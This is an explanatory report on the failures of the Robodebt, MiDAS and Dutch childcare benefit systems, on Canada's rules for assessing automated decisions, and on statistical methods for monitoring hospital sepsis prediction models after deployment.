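| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit received | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Total over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt equal to four-fifths of the benefit she received.

Averaging can also miss a real debt. Someone who earned A$200 every second fortnight and reported none of it was overpaid A$50 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$650 in total. Her average income was A$100 a fortnight, which is the most she may earn without losing benefit, so the calculation finds no debt.

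Income averaging works for people with steady incomes, but the people Robodebt targeted often moved in and out of work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* uses government data from 2010-11 to 2018-19. People on the two main benefits for unemployed and young people made up 75% of those affected, and between 20% and 40% of recipients of these benefits had earnings while they received them. The department could have tested averaging on people whose fortnightly earnings it already knew. In 2014, before the scheme began, a government lawyer also warned the department that spreading income over a year might be inconsistent with the law.

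*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

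Every debt that relied on averaging was therefore wrong in law, but this 100% error rate is a different measure from Michigan's. The government cancelled the debts without recalculating each one, so the cancellations do not show how many people had actually been overpaid.

### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model scored each application by the risk that it was inaccurate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Officials then reviewed high-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why the score was high.

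Nationality was one of the model's indicators. Amnesty found that the authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before it began using the model (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The country's data protection regulator found unlawful and discriminatory uses of nationality in the model and elsewhere. BTW Media divides the regulator's findings into three: the processing of dual nationality, the indicator in the model, and the selection of people for checks based on their nationality.

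The best-known number in the case, 1.4 million, is how many people still had a dual nationality on the tax authority's files in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), although the authority should have deleted the information in 2014. It does not count people whom the model wrongly flagged. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Neither figure is an error rate for the model. To calculate one, an auditor would need to know how many applications scored high and how many of those were in order.

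The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

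### Faults in the software and faults in the rules

Robodebt's software did the arithmetic correctly, but the policy wrongly treated average income as proof of what someone earned in a given fortnight. Testers who used the department's own debt calculations as ground truth would have found the system almost perfectly accurate. Exposing the error required comparing the results with payslips or having a lawyer read the statute.

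MiDAS's averaging created false discrepancies, and the agency then treated discrepancies as fraud, although they can also result from a claimant's honest mistake. Better wage data would have removed many of the discrepancies but would not have shown whether a claimant intended fraud.

In the Dutch case, the model's faults are harder to separate from the effects of the law. The model's use of nationality was a fault, and its training data could make it worse. An authority finds errors only in the applications it checks, so if it checks one nationality more often, it will find more errors in that group. A model trained on the results will rate the group as riskier. The size of the repayments, however, resulted from how officials and judges interpreted the law at the time. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her own share of the childcare bill could lose the whole year's benefit.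 Even a model that identified incomplete paperwork perfectly would have exposed parents to that rule.

### Why appeals did not stop the systems

In Michigan, people accused of fraud could appeal, but many did not know they had to. The state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people missed the deadline. A successful appeal reversed only that person's finding, and MiDAS continued to process everyone else in the same way. The agency ended automatic findings the year claimants sued it in federal court, and then left such decisions to trained staff.

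Australians could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to numerous tribunal rulings against income averaging and several inquiries by oversight agencies, none of which ended the scheme. The rulings came from the tribunal's first tier, whose decisions were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases. The department could have appealed to the second tier, where a ruling would have been public. Instead, it accepted each loss and continued to average other people's incomes.

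Complaints to politicians were no more effective. In the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later government accused earlier ministers of dismissing concerns from victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years. In November 2019, with a test case before the Federal Court, the government of the day announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. It conceded in court that such a debt was invalid.

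Dutch parents, by contrast, lost in court. The Raad van State, the highest administrative court, upheld demands for full repayment until it changed its reading of the law in October 2019. Anyone who monitored the tax authority by its record in court would have concluded that its decisions were sound. The head of the data protection regulator later described the court's rulings as "of an unprecedented seriousness". The policy changed only under pressure from the press and parliament. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law.

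### What overturned appeals can measure

The Michigan auditor's figure of 92% is a share of appeals, and people often quote it as the error rate of the system. The two can be far apart. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 fraud findings, 500 people appeal and 460 of them win. At least 460 findings were wrong, which is 4.6% of the total. The other 9,500 people may all have committed fraud, or none of them may have, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4.6% to 99.6%. If a is the share of people who appeal and v the share of appeals that succeed, the limits are:

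a × v ≤ error rate ≤ a × v + (1 − a)

The range widens as fewer people appeal. Analysts cannot narrow it by assuming that unappealed cases resemble appealed ones, because people do not appeal at random. Those with good evidence and a lawyer are more likely to appeal, which pushes the success rate of appeals above the overall error rate. But the system may be wrong most often about the people least able to appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia describes people who could not respond to Robodebt letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, and the department used averaged income for them by default.

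An agency can estimate the error rate among unappealed cases by reviewing a random sample. If the agency in the example checks 400 of its 9,500 unappealed cases and finds 160 wrong, the estimated rate is 40%, give or take five percentage points. Adding the 460 successful appeals gives an overall error rate between about 38% and 47%. At the £21.43 that Britain's DWP paid councils for each housing benefit review, the 400 checks would cost less than £9,000. Michigan's later reviews were similar but much larger. Across both groups of cases, about 70% of findings were wrong, well below the 92% among appeals.

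Reviewers need better evidence than the original decision-maker had. Officials who recalculated Robodebt debts from the same tax records would have confirmed nearly all of them. Reviewers also need the right legal test, which Dutch officials lacked until the court changed its position. Reviewing a random sample of decisions removes the bias in who appeals, but it can't correct for reviewers using the wrong standard.

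Appeals remain useful as a warning, and the reasons for their outcomes are more informative than the success rate. A single cause accounted for 72% of the reversals that Michigan reported in May 2017. If several tribunal members independently reject the same calculation, they have found a fault that affects everyone it was applied to, even if few people appealed. To act on such a finding, an agency has to record the grounds for each appeal decision and give someone the power to suspend the calculation.

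### Canada's risk questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, several years before comparable US federal rules. New systems had to comply from April 2020. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they start designing a system. They must complete it again before launch to check that the answers match the system they built, and they publish this second version.

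The current form in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
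| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies.

Suppose a benefit office's system has a raw score of 95 out of 169, or 56%, which puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. The system stays at Level III with 61 mitigation points, but one more point lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, and moves it to Level II, where that requirement doesn't apply.

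Another weakness of the scoring is that departments are told to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A team that has never investigated how its system treats people with disabilities can therefore score lower than a team that has looked and found a problem. The data questions also carry slightly more points than the impact questions, so the kind of data a system uses can count as much toward the score as what happens to people.

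### Duties at each level

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* links the levels to these duties:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
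| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Same as Level III |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of department | Treasury Board |

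A department can also satisfy the peer review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must also explain its decisions. For lower-risk systems, it can publish a general explanation of common results. For higher-risk systems, it must give an individual explanation to each person it refuses a benefit, including how to challenge the decision.

Some duties apply at every level. Before launch, a department must consult its lawyers and set up tests of the data and model for bias and other causes of unfair results. After launch, it must monitor outcomes on a schedule, publish information on the system's effectiveness, and tell people about any available route to challenge a decision. But the 2023 text does not specify what to measure, a maximum error rate or a minimum monitoring frequency. Each department has to design its own monitoring controls, and the monitoring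 rule is no stricter for high-risk systems than for low-risk ones.

These duties would have had mixed effects in the three scandals. If MiDAS had been rated Level III or IV, it could not have issued fraud findings on its own. But Dutch officials already reviewed the high-scoring applications and still treated innocent parents as fraudsters. Australia's government had legal advice about averaging before Robodebt began, so a duty to consult lawyers would have added little unless it also required someone to publish the advice or act on it.

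The lowest level requires few safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers one example, a tool that helps staff manage employment insurance work. Its raw score of 30 and mitigation score of 29 made it Level I, with no peer review and no notice to claimants. Officers recalculate a claimant's file if she asks about it, but this safeguard relies on claimants noticing possible errors, and they have less reason to look for them without a notice.

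### The 2025 amendments and the limits of the directive

The government last amended the directive on June 24, 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes include stronger testing and monitoring, clearer accountability for senior officials and more detailed assessment questions.

The proposals behind the amendments addressed several failures seen in the benefit scandals. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding accuracy to the list of things departments must test. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, then use these records to find and correct faults. Ways to challenge a decision would have to be timely, effective and easy to use. Before launch, a senior official would approve a summary of how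 the system met the rules and send it to the secretariat. The current assessment tool refers to a reporting duty with the same subsection number as the proposed summary, which suggests that the secretariat adopted some form of it.

The directive leaves out many systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts about 97 institutions that must comply. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit, is exempt under its own founding law. Systems from before April 2020 are also exempt unless a department significantly changes them. Extending a system to a different group of clients counts as a significant change, which guards against one cause of covariate shift. Unplanned drift does not trigger the rule, so departments have to find it through scheduled monitoring.

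The guide includes simple rule-based systems if they assist or replace human judgment, but excludes those that only automate calculations or apply clear legal criteria. Robodebt's averaging could be classified either way. A department could call it a calculation that needed no assessment, while a critic could answer that it replaced an official's judgment about what someone had earned, and so falls within the directive.

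### Evidence on compliance

Departments published few assessments in the directive's first years. By February 2021 there was only one, from the Treasury Board itself, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. In April 2024, CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that Joanna Redden, a professor at Western University, had assembled a database of 303 automated tools, 95% of them in federal agencies. The official register held 18 assessments at the time. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that year that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department.

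The compliance rate cannot be calculated from these sources, because neither the Treasury Board nor Redden's database gives the number of systems that fall under the directive. Eighteen out of 303 is 6%, but the Treasury Board replied that many of the tools have no direct effect on individuals or businesses, and the database includes pilots that had ended and software that tracks invasive plants and detects whales. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa observes only that departments are meant to publish their assessments and that some have done so.

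In November 2025 the government published a register of its AI systems, which came closer to supplying that count. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% were for internal use. Internal systems can still affect the public, because a claimant can lose her benefit over a fraud score that only caseworkers see. The register records details such as a system's purpose, developer, data sources and results, but Das and colleagues found little in it about the discretion staff exercise, the training they need or how they handle uncertain outputs. They warn that registers of this kind may offer "visibility without contestability".

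## Hospital prediction models and the problem of missing outcomes, 2020 to 2026

Hospitals can't check a prediction model's warnings as easily as a benefit agency can recheck a random sample of its fraud findings against payslips, because doctors treat the patients the model flags. In the records, a patient who stayed well because of treatment looks the same as one who was never in danger. Much of the evidence on this problem concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives but the first symptoms are vague, so many hospitals use software that tries to predict which patients will develop it.

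### The 2021 test of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

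Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model by then. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

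The researchers measured the model's discrimination, its ability to give higher scores to patients who go on to develop sepsis than to those who don't. The model's c-statistic (also called the AUC or AUROC) was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The table shows the results at an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
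|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in 660 of the 843 cases it caught. An alert might have sped up treatment in the other 183.

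The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons why the Michigan team's figures differed from Epic's. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently. It also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and left out scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

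Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before launch. It also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

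The choice of threshold affects the number of alerts but not the c-statistic, which is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The point about tuning is stronger, because a model adjusted to Michigan's patients might have ranked them better.

### Scores that followed the doctors' suspicions

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of when the model's scores became accurate. The study covered 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis.

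| Scores included | C-statistic |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect what clinicians already believe. A doctor who thinks a patient has sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and the score rises once those orders appear in the record. A hospital that monitored scores over whole stays would have recorded 0.87 and seen no reason to worry, although the model's predictions were close to chance when a warning could have helped.

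The 2021 study also found poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop sepsis. Calibration can worsen even when discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients by risk, does not. If every patient's true risk doubles, the ranking stays the same but each predicted risk is half what it should be. The heart surgery model EuroSCORE's estimates instead became too high, while it continued to rank patients well. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (2026) cites a study of four deployed clinical AI systems in which calibration degraded earlier and more consistently than discrimination.

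### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Several independent evaluations appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in live use at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test at Mass General Brigham, in which clinicians never saw the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports another silent test, at three hospitals in the Boston area.

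| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Adjusted to local patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clinicians saw alerts | Yes | No | No |
| C-statistic | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 60% | 82% | 62% |
| Alerts that were right | 13–26% | 11% | 14.5% |

The revised model discriminates much better than the original, whose c-statistics ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the four health systems. The revised model did better at every site and every threshold. Epic's figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86, fall within the range found by independent testing of that version. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

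Performance still varied between hospitals. Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and the resulting threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, the researchers excluded the 30% of septic patients who met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count. Catching 60% of the remaining cases amounts to about 42% of all cases.

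The measured result also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and scores and got c-statistics of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The choice of patients mattered as well. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, the c-statistic was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

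Tuttle and colleagues found that the way analysts count predictions had an even larger effect. The usual method takes one score per stay, either the highest in the eight hours before onset, for patients who develop sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay, for everyone else. This gave a c-statistic of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. The method discards false alerts from earlier in a septic patient's stay, and it uses the time of onset, which nobody on the ward knows in advance. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the c-statistic fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

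Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one so that staff receive fewer. In the same study, an eight-hour mute lowered the hourly c-statistic to 0.53, perhaps because early false alerts caused later true ones to be muted. Monitoring only the model would miss this drop, because the drop comes from how the hospital delivers alerts.

### When treatment makes a right alert look wrong

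Once doctors act on a model's alerts, the records no longer show what would have happened without the alerts. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and 100 of the 200 would develop a complication if nobody intervened. Doctors give 100 of the flagged patients a treatment that prevents 40 cases. Another 25 patients develop the complication without being flagged.

| | True performance | Performance in the records |
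|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were right | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Cases the model caught | 100 of 125 (80%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| Patients without the complication whom the model left alone | 775 of 875 (89%) | 775 of 915 (85%) |
| Unflagged patients who stayed well | 775 of 800 (97%) | 775 of 800 (97%) |

The model hasn't changed, but three of its four results look worse. A more effective treatment would make them look worse still. The hospital might respond by switching off a model that prevents 40 complications per 1,000 patients.

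Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a published hospital model to simulate how treating flagged patients affects a model's measured performance. They changed the records as if doctors had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented more of the bad outcomes. As both rates approached 100%, the c-statistic fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's true performance did not change. It fell below chance because treatment prevented the bad outcomes among patients with high scores and left the ones the model had missed.

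The last row of the example stays the same only if the model influences doctors through alerts alone. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts the risk of unplanned readmission and lets doctors see its predictions. They point out that treating high-risk patients makes the share of correct alerts look too low and the share of correct all-clears look too high.

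Treatment can also make a model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient with failing organs but no infection, the patient is counted as having sepsis and the alert as correct. The researchers thought this was unlikely to have affected their results much, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after launch and all four health systems had already used alerts from the old model. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals relied on them for patient care.

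### Remedies and what they assume

A silent test before launch, such as the one by Dutta and colleagues, provides a baseline that the model's alerts haven't distorted. After launch, a hospital needs another way to find out what would have happened without the alerts.

| Remedy | What the hospital must assume or accept |
|---|---|
| Withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients | It is ethical to withhold them, and enough patients can take part |
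| Randomise the treatment | The same, plus the cost of a trial |
| Pause the treatment for everyone | Patients can safely go without, and staff can do other work |
| Look only at untreated patients | Doctors choose whom to treat for no reason beyond the score |
| Give more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones | The records hold every reason for treatment, and some patients of each kind go untreated |
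| Add the prevented cases back in | The hospital knows how well the treatment works |

Withholding alerts at random requires the fewest assumptions, but it exposes patients to preventable harm. To estimate the share of correct alerts to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital in the example would need outcomes for roughly 96 flagged patients whose doctors saw no alert. If alerts prevent 40 complications per 200 flagged patients, withholding them for 96 patients would lead to about 19 preventable complications. Ansari and colleagues note that withholding alerts is harder to justify once clinicians treat the model as part of standard care.

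In a trial that randomises the treatment, the control group's outcomes show the model's true performance, but small control groups give uncertain results. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) therefore use the treated group as well. Averaging the two groups' c-statistics could lead a hospital to choose the worse of two models, because it underrates a model that gives its highest scores to the patients who benefit most from treatment. Chen and colleagues instead use the control group to estimate each patient's risk without treatment, then weight the treated patients so that together they resemble an untreated group. In their tests on synthetic and real data, this picked the better model more consistently than using the control group alone.

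Looking only at untreated patients takes little work, but doctors usually have information that the model lacks. In the example, suppose doctors could tell who looked ill, so that 80 of the 100 treated patients would have developed the complication without treatment, compared with 20 of the 100 untreated patients. Counting only the untreated patients would then give an estimate that 20% of alerts were right, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 30%. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives two conditions under which the method can still detect a change in the model. One is that doctors' choices depend on nothing relevant beyond the score. The other is that doctors may use further information, but the resulting bias stays constant over time.

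Weighting corrects for doctors' reasons for treating patients when those reasons appear in the records. If doctors treat four in five patients with a fever, each untreated patient with a fever counts five times. The method fails if the hospital treats everyone above a certain score, because there are no untreated patients above that score to represent the others. Chen and colleagues observe that hospitals often assign follow-up care by such a rule.

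Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented cases back in. For the share of alerts that are right, the correction is:

true share = recorded share + (cases prevented ÷ alerts)

In the example, that is 30% + 40 ÷ 200 = 50%. Nobody can count prevented cases directly, so the hospital must estimate them from the effect of the treatment and the number of extra patients treated. If the treatment lowers risk by 40 percentage points on average and 100 more patients get it, it prevents 40 cases. If it lowers risk by only 30 points, it prevents 30, and the true share of correct alerts is 45%. An error in the estimated effect matters less when the model changes who gets a scarce treatment, such as an intensive care bed, without increasing the total number treated.

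The correction worked well in simulations, but it covers only models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient, and the Epic model makes a new one every 15 minutes. The correction also assumes that no unrecorded factor distorts the estimate of the treatment's effect, and the hospital can't test that assumption.

Ansari and colleagues raise doubts about two simpler options. A developer could include treatment as an input to the model, but doctors treat sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with danger and raise the scores of patients whom the treatment protects. A hospital could also monitor overall outcomes, such as deaths from sepsis, but these outcomes can stay flat because doctors ignore an accurate model, or improve because of a mild flu season.

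Some researchers have tried to establish first whether a model changes outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing this with an experiment on a fixed number of cases, which gives a yes-or-no answer and is repeated at intervals because the answer can change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes another method, meant to tell whether the model or something else caused a drift. If the model doesn't affect outcomes, the hospital can use its ordinary records to monitor it.

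### Two questions, two tests

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should use separate formal hypothesis tests to check whether the data have changed and whether the model has got worse, two questions hospitals often mix up. Current checks, they say, are manual and sporadic, and tend to use averages that can hide a decline in one group of patients.

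The first test compares the data before and after deployment. Its starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the two distributions are the same:

p(before) = p(after)

The second compares a measure of performance M, such as the share of cases caught, and allows for a tolerated loss τ:

M(before) − M(after) ≤ τ

A hospital rejects the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, and raises an alarm, only if the data would be very unlikely were that hypothesis true. If it uses a 5% significance level, it accepts a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. It can also calculate the test's power, the chance of detecting a decline of a given size. If there is no alarm, a manager can then see whether the test was likely to detect a problem.

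Testing for changes in the data separately from changes in performance avoids needless retraining when a data change is harmless, such as when there are more older patients but the model works equally well for them. The input test can also run immediately, while the performance test has to wait for ground truth. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing performance after detecting a change in the data, then looking for the affected patients if performance has declined.

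A further version of the test can detect a change in how errors are distributed across patients even when average accuracy stays the same. This could happen if a model became less accurate on surgical wards and more accurate in the emergency department by the same amount.

The sequence can miss concept drift, a change in P(Y|X), if a hospital monitors only inputs in the first stage. Concept drift can occur without any change in the inputs, in which case the first test would not detect it and the second would never run. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift, but it requires outcomes. A hospital therefore needs to test performance on a schedule even when its inputs look stable.

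Dolin and colleagues also consider letting the model learn continuously from new cases. Such a model could adapt quickly, but it would need a steady supply of outcomes, and it might learn from noise and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. The hospital would also have no fixed version to audit.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

If outcomes arrive late or treatment has altered them, a hospital can try to estimate accuracy without them. One method relies on the model's own predicted risks. If the model is well calibrated, 100 flagged patients with a predicted risk of 20% should include about 20 true cases. Suppose the mix of flagged patients changes after launch as follows:

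| Predicted risk | Flagged at launch | Flagged now | Expected true cases now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 200 | 40 |
| 60% | 100 | 200 | 120 |
| All | 400 | 400 | 160 |

The expected share of correct alerts was 30% at launch (120 out of 400) and is now 40%. The hospital gets this figure on the day of the alerts, and treatment can't distort it because the calculation uses no outcomes. A related method weights the accuracy measured for each type of patient at launch by how common that type is now.

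Both methods assume that P(Y|X) has stayed the same. If better infection control halves every patient's true risk without changing the inputs, 80 of the 400 alerts are right instead of 160, or 20%. The estimate stays at 40% because the inputs and scores haven't changed. No calculation that uses only inputs and scores can detect the difference. Dolin and colleagues say that hospitals usually can't verify the assumption without testing it explicitly, which requires outcome data.

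Hospitals can also use a surrogate, an outcome that is available earlier or is easier to measure and tends to correlate with the real one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts 30-day survival. A hospital could monitor how well it predicts five-day survival and treat a decline as an early warning. This can reveal some concept drift because it uses real events, but the link between the surrogate and the outcome can also change. Billing codes are another common surrogate, and their use was one reason Epic's early figures for its sepsis model differed from Michigan's.

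A hospital can learn more from a small number of true outcomes if it chooses the cases carefully. Dolin and colleagues suggest having clinicians review the patients with the least certain predictions, since those predictions are often where errors are concentrated. This makes declines in performance easier to find, but the error rate in that sample will be higher than the overall rate, so the hospital shouldn't report it as a measure of the model's overall accuracy.

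### Cost, small hospitals and false alarms

Formal tests for a drop in a model's performance can be impractical for a small hospital. Suppose a model caught 80% of sepsis cases in testing, and a hospital wants to know if the share has dropped below 75%. If it has fallen to 70%, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 480 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With sepsis in 3.3% of stays, as in the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the test would require about 14,600 stays, or almost three years of data at a hospital with 5,000 stays a year.

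More frequent testing doesn't solve the problem, because each extra test can raise a false alarm. A hospital that runs a separate test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes. If it tests 20 measures or patient groups at once, the chance is 64% each time, assuming the results are independent. Cumulative sum charts and other sequential methods can control the false-alarm rate over a longer period, but they detect real problems more slowly, so more patients are exposed to a faulty model.

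Feng and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), show how the choice of measure affects this. A hospital could require the average share of correct alerts to stay above a minimum. Staff would easily understand this measure, but it responds slowly. The hospital could instead set limits for each group of patients, which would need more data. It could also check that predicted risks are not too extreme for any type of patient. This is the most sensitive option, but it might raise an alarm about a problem that affects only a few people or has existed from the start.

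Determining outcomes takes a lot of work if clinicians have to read patients' files. Automated definitions take less work, but Dutta and colleagues' c-statistics differed by 0.09 depending on which definition they used. A hospital that changed its definition could see its c-statistic change by more than the drift it was looking for.

These objections weaken the case for every hospital running a full set of tests on its own, but they don't justify leaving models unchecked, since a small hospital with too little data to detect a decline also has too little to show that its model still works. It can still check simple things with little effort, such as whether data feeds have broken, how many alerts the model sends and how often staff act on them.

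### The vendor or the hospital

A vendor can combine results from many hospitals. Ten hospitals the size of the one in the example would together see 480 sepsis cases in about three and a half months. The vendor also knows when it has changed the software. But combined results hide the local differences that Wong and colleagues found, and a vendor has a commercial interest in favorable results. Only the hospital knows how its staff respond to alerts, how long it mutes them and whether a department has changed how it records data.

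Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, propose that developers of generative AI track drift and system stability, while the organisations that adopt it check its safety in clinical work. They think complaints and reports of serious harm are unlikely to be enough on their own, and they warn that separate data systems may prevent developers and hospitals from combining what they know. Most of the authors work for Google, which develops such systems.

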